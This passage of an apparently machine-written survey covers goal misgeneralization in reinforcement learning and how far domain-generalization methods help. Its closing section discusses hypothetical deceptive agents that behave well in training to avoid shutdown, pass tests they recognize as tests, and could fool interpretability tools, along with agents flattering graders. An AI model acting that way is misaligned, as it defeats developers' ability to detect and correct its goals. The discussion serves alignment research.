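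Under the same restriction, MOOSA shows the clearest recent gain over standard training, on motor faults in MMDG-Bench. The table compares this gain with the others, including two from earlier experiments on group labels and oracle selection.

| Setting | What the method has that ERM lacks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed images, SWAD or DiWA | Weights from many steps or runs | 2.4 to 2.7 |
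| DomainBed images, MIRO | A frozen copy of the pretrained network | 1.7 to 12.6 |
| Motor faults, MOOSA | Training tasks that connect the sensors | 8.3 |
| Sentiment by annotator | The annotator's profile | 41.4, perhaps with familiar annotators |
| Star ratings by new reviewers | Other reviews by the same person | 1.2 |
| Rare groups, reweighting | Group labels in training | About 10 (worst group) |
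| Colored MNIST with color reversed, IRM | A penalty for unstable features, with target labels to tune it | About 30 over ERM tuned the same way |

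## What the record implies for goal misgeneralization

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature gives wrong labels in a new domain. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward, can fail in a related way by competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend when it meets a new situation. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

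### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places in new levels, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes this failure from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where designers reward an imperfect proxy for what they want.

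Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a model if its behavior amounts to performing some task well, without assuming that it has desires. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that gets stuck has lost a capability, which is usually less harmful. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to follow an expert partner to colored spheres in the right order. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than one that moved at random.

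Success rates can hide goal misgeneralization. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* levels where the coin was always at the end. The agent still collected 59.1% of coins when they were placed randomly, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.5%, because the coin was often in its way.

A small change to the training data greatly reduces the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *coinrun videos*, which accompany the work of Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level still learned to collect them anywhere. Other games need more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within increasingly large regions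 around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### An argument from classifiers to agents

The weak record of domain generalization methods suggests a pessimistic argument about such agents:

1. An unintended goal can fit the training data as well as the intended one.
2. Choosing between the two goals requires an assumption or more data.
3. In classification, algorithms that supplied such assumptions seldom beat ERM.
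4. A change of training algorithm alone is therefore unlikely to give an agent the intended goal.

Armstrong and colleagues come close to making this argument. They cite the DomainBed results as evidence that generalization methods hardly beat the baseline, and they describe goal misgeneralization as the same kind of failure, though they argue that it can be solved. Langosco and colleagues are more hopeful about the methods themselves. They suggest that learning invariant predictors, as IRM tries to do, might help an agent identify the true cause of its reward, but they didn't test this.

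In CoinRun, the two goals fit the training data equally well by design. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result. Suppose two goals call for the same behavior in every training situation but very different behavior elsewhere. If a training process can return any capable agent that is optimal in training, it can return one that misgeneralizes. The proof does not show that this is likely.

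A model can also learn an unintended goal that fits the training data slightly worse than the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, when it could have been collecting apples, although it had never earned a reward for a shield. The training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart, but too few situations in which the difference mattered. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

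The earlier example of two worlds with identical training data shows why an assumption or more data is needed. But every training algorithm already favors some solutions over others, whether or not its designers intended this. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these tendencies in 108 agents. They trained each agent to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them to find a second object. They then tested which object each agent chose in 276 pairs. For each agent, a single score per object was enough to predict which object it would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced these choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

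Designers may be able to predict some unintended goals and change the training accordingly, but the predictions may not carry over to other settings. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it followed color rather than shape.

The step from classification to agents is the weakest part of the argument. IRM's record on photographs is almost irrelevant to the original CoinRun experiment, where the coin is at the end of every training level. However a designer divides those levels into domains, going right works equally well in all of them, so an invariance penalty would not discourage it. If many levels have the coin elsewhere, ordinary training can learn the intended goal without an invariance penalty. An invariance method could be useful when such levels are too rare for ordinary training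 but more common in some domains than in others. The image benchmarks give some reason to doubt that it would succeed in that case, but they don't test it.

The conclusion is therefore secure when the training data never distinguish between the two goals and the new algorithm adds no suitable assumption, but in other cases it is a cautious guess.

### Why goals might be easier to fix

The benchmarks may have tested the wrong kind of shift for goal misgeneralization, since few of their realistic datasets break a correlation that held in training, as CoinRun does. This weakens the inference, but CelebA and NICO do break such correlations, and the specialized methods did not beat standard training on them either.

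A better objection is that designers of agents can often create the training situations they need. A game designer can move a coin, for example, while a hospital can't order scans from every future scanner. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, recommends deliberately widening the training data for AI systems. Shah and colleagues agree that diversity helps, but point out that designers would have to anticipate which differences matter. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants rather than arrange meetings where people prefer, and nothing in its training separates the two goals.

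Pretraining is another reason for optimism, because a language model trained on large amounts of text about what people want may already represent the intended goal. Further training would then only have to select it. The image results lend this some support, since Teterwak and colleagues found that fine-tuned models do best where the pretrained features already match the correct class. In robotics, *GIFT* (2026) grounds learned rewards in a person's high-level intent, instead of correlations in the training data, to help them generalize.

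But a model can represent a goal without acting on it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables, where the correct behavior was to request the missing values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher is an old model, and newer ones may well avoid this mistake.

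### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to find informative training levels without knowing the unintended goal beforehand. Their approach uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent earns there. An adversary repeatedly selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

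Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse, which gets nothing when the cheese is always elsewhere. Its maximum regret, the largest gap in any level between the best possible reward and its own, is 1. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret in every level, so any agent within 0.01 of the lowest possible maximum regret falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible reward in each level. The paper's guarantee rests on this reasoning and covers any new mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

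The method resembles GroupDRO with each level as a group, except that it subtracts the best achievable result. Without that subtraction, the adversary could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is unreachable, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The last column gives the approximate share of training levels that had to separate the goals before ordinary training on randomly drawn levels succeeded.

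| Game | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version, which also trains on edited copies of useful levels, worked well in all three games even at 0.001%. But it calculated regret with a program that solves each maze exactly, and few real tasks have such a program.

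A more practical version estimates the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. This failed in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary rarely chose them. The version with edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe another weakness. Once the agent can't reduce its highest regret any further, the adversary keeps selecting the levels with that regret, and learning stalls even if the agent could improve in others.

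These results support the view that data matter more than the training objective. When the original levels never separated the goals, the method worked only if its edits could create levels that separated them. The method also needs a correct reward in those unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

### Learning several goals and asking which is meant

A different approach is to keep several explanations of the training data and ask a person to choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced such a method for classifiers, called DivDis, which trains one network with two or more outputs. Each output must fit the labeled data, but their predictions on unlabeled target data must be as statistically independent as possible. A few target labels then determine which output to keep.

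Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had a matching background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. Using target labels to choose between the ordinary models raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, because both had learned nearly the same rule. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0%. JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them.

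The unlabeled Waterbirds images included birds on mismatched backgrounds, on which the two outputs could differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms that such methods work better when the spurious correlation is weaker in the unlabeled data than in the training data. If every available photograph of a camel shows sand, these methods can't use the photographs to separate "camel" from "sand".

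Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their algorithm, ACE, recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 new levels, without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person can choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After more training in the new levels with the chosen function, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.4%.

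Some of the gain may come from extra practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its candidates. Finding them is the difficult part, because a person can choose the intended goal only if the algorithm has produced it.

### Making a reward model use the image

Many developers train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from human or AI judgments to score answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for questions about images on each of three datasets, then tested each model on all three. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1% on the other two.

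The models had learned to judge answers from the text alone. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the training dataset by only 1.2 points on average. In one dataset, developers had created the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, so a model could identify many of them by their irrelevant descriptions, without the picture.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the text alone and used it to find examples that require the image. With L for the main model's loss on an example and T for the text-only model's loss, the example gets the weight

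T / (T + L)

The weight is 0.8 if T is 2.0 and L is 0.5, and 0.2 if the text is enough and T is 0.1 while L is 0.4. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell slightly, to 90.2%.

The reward models with better scores also selected better answers. On MM-Vet, a visual question answering test, a language model scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing the best of 64 answers with one of the standard reward models lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

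A change to the loss produced a gain of 10 points without data from the other datasets, which is an exception to the pattern in image classification. It worked because the researchers could specify in advance that a shortcut would be a judgment that doesn't need the image. Designers often lack such knowledge about an agent's goals. An accurate reward model doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization either, since the agent in CoinRun misgeneralized despite receiving the correct reward in every training level.

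### When a misaligned agent passes every test

The experiments so far rely on situations in which the wrong goal leads to visibly wrong behavior. Shah and colleagues describe a case where such a situation might not arise before deployment. They compare a model that does its task as intended with one that has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically during training, so the training score can't distinguish them.

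Validation fails more completely for a deceptive agent than it did for classifiers. A set of images with the colors reversed would expose a Colored MNIST model that relies on color, but a deceptive agent could pass any test it recognized as a test. Training on high-regret levels wouldn't expose it either, because its regret would be zero in every simulated level. *Distributional Shifts*, a forum wiki page, points out that the inputs don't have to change in the usual sense. Mistakes can have serious consequences in deployment but not in training, and a system that detects this difference could use it to decide when to misbehave. *Broadening the training set for alignment* acknowledges that wider training data don't directly address *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model runs its own search for ways to achieve an objective.

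*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at Goodfire AI, argues that it is too optimistic even to assume that the intended goal and the wrong one fit training equally well. If human graders reward flattery, an agent that flatters them will score higher than an honest one, so training will favor the wrong goal. Strictly speaking, this is a flaw in the reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but both could occur in the same system.

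The post also argues that errors in skill, unlike errors in goals, tend to correct themselves. An agent with a wrong rule for calculating logarithms will notice that its code fails, but an agent that wants people to depend on it gets no comparable signal that this desire is a mistake. If this is right, the tendency of more accurate models to do better after a shift offers little reassurance about goals, because that tendency concerns skill.

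The case for deception rests mostly on arguments and hypothetical examples. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their experiments to produce goal misgeneralization, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice. But if a deceptive agent did emerge, developers would need evidence about how a model reaches its decisions, because choosing one that behaves better would not be enough.

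*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a small example of such evidence. It trains an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree, in a grid where the goal and the lava never move. Reading the tree revealed that the agent hadn't learned the general task, and tests with new positions confirmed this. The agent got stuck in these tests, so Shah and colleagues would probably classify the failure as a loss of capability. Large neural networks are also much harder to read than a small tree. Shah and colleagues add that penalizing deception found by interpretability tools might produce a model that also deceives the tools.
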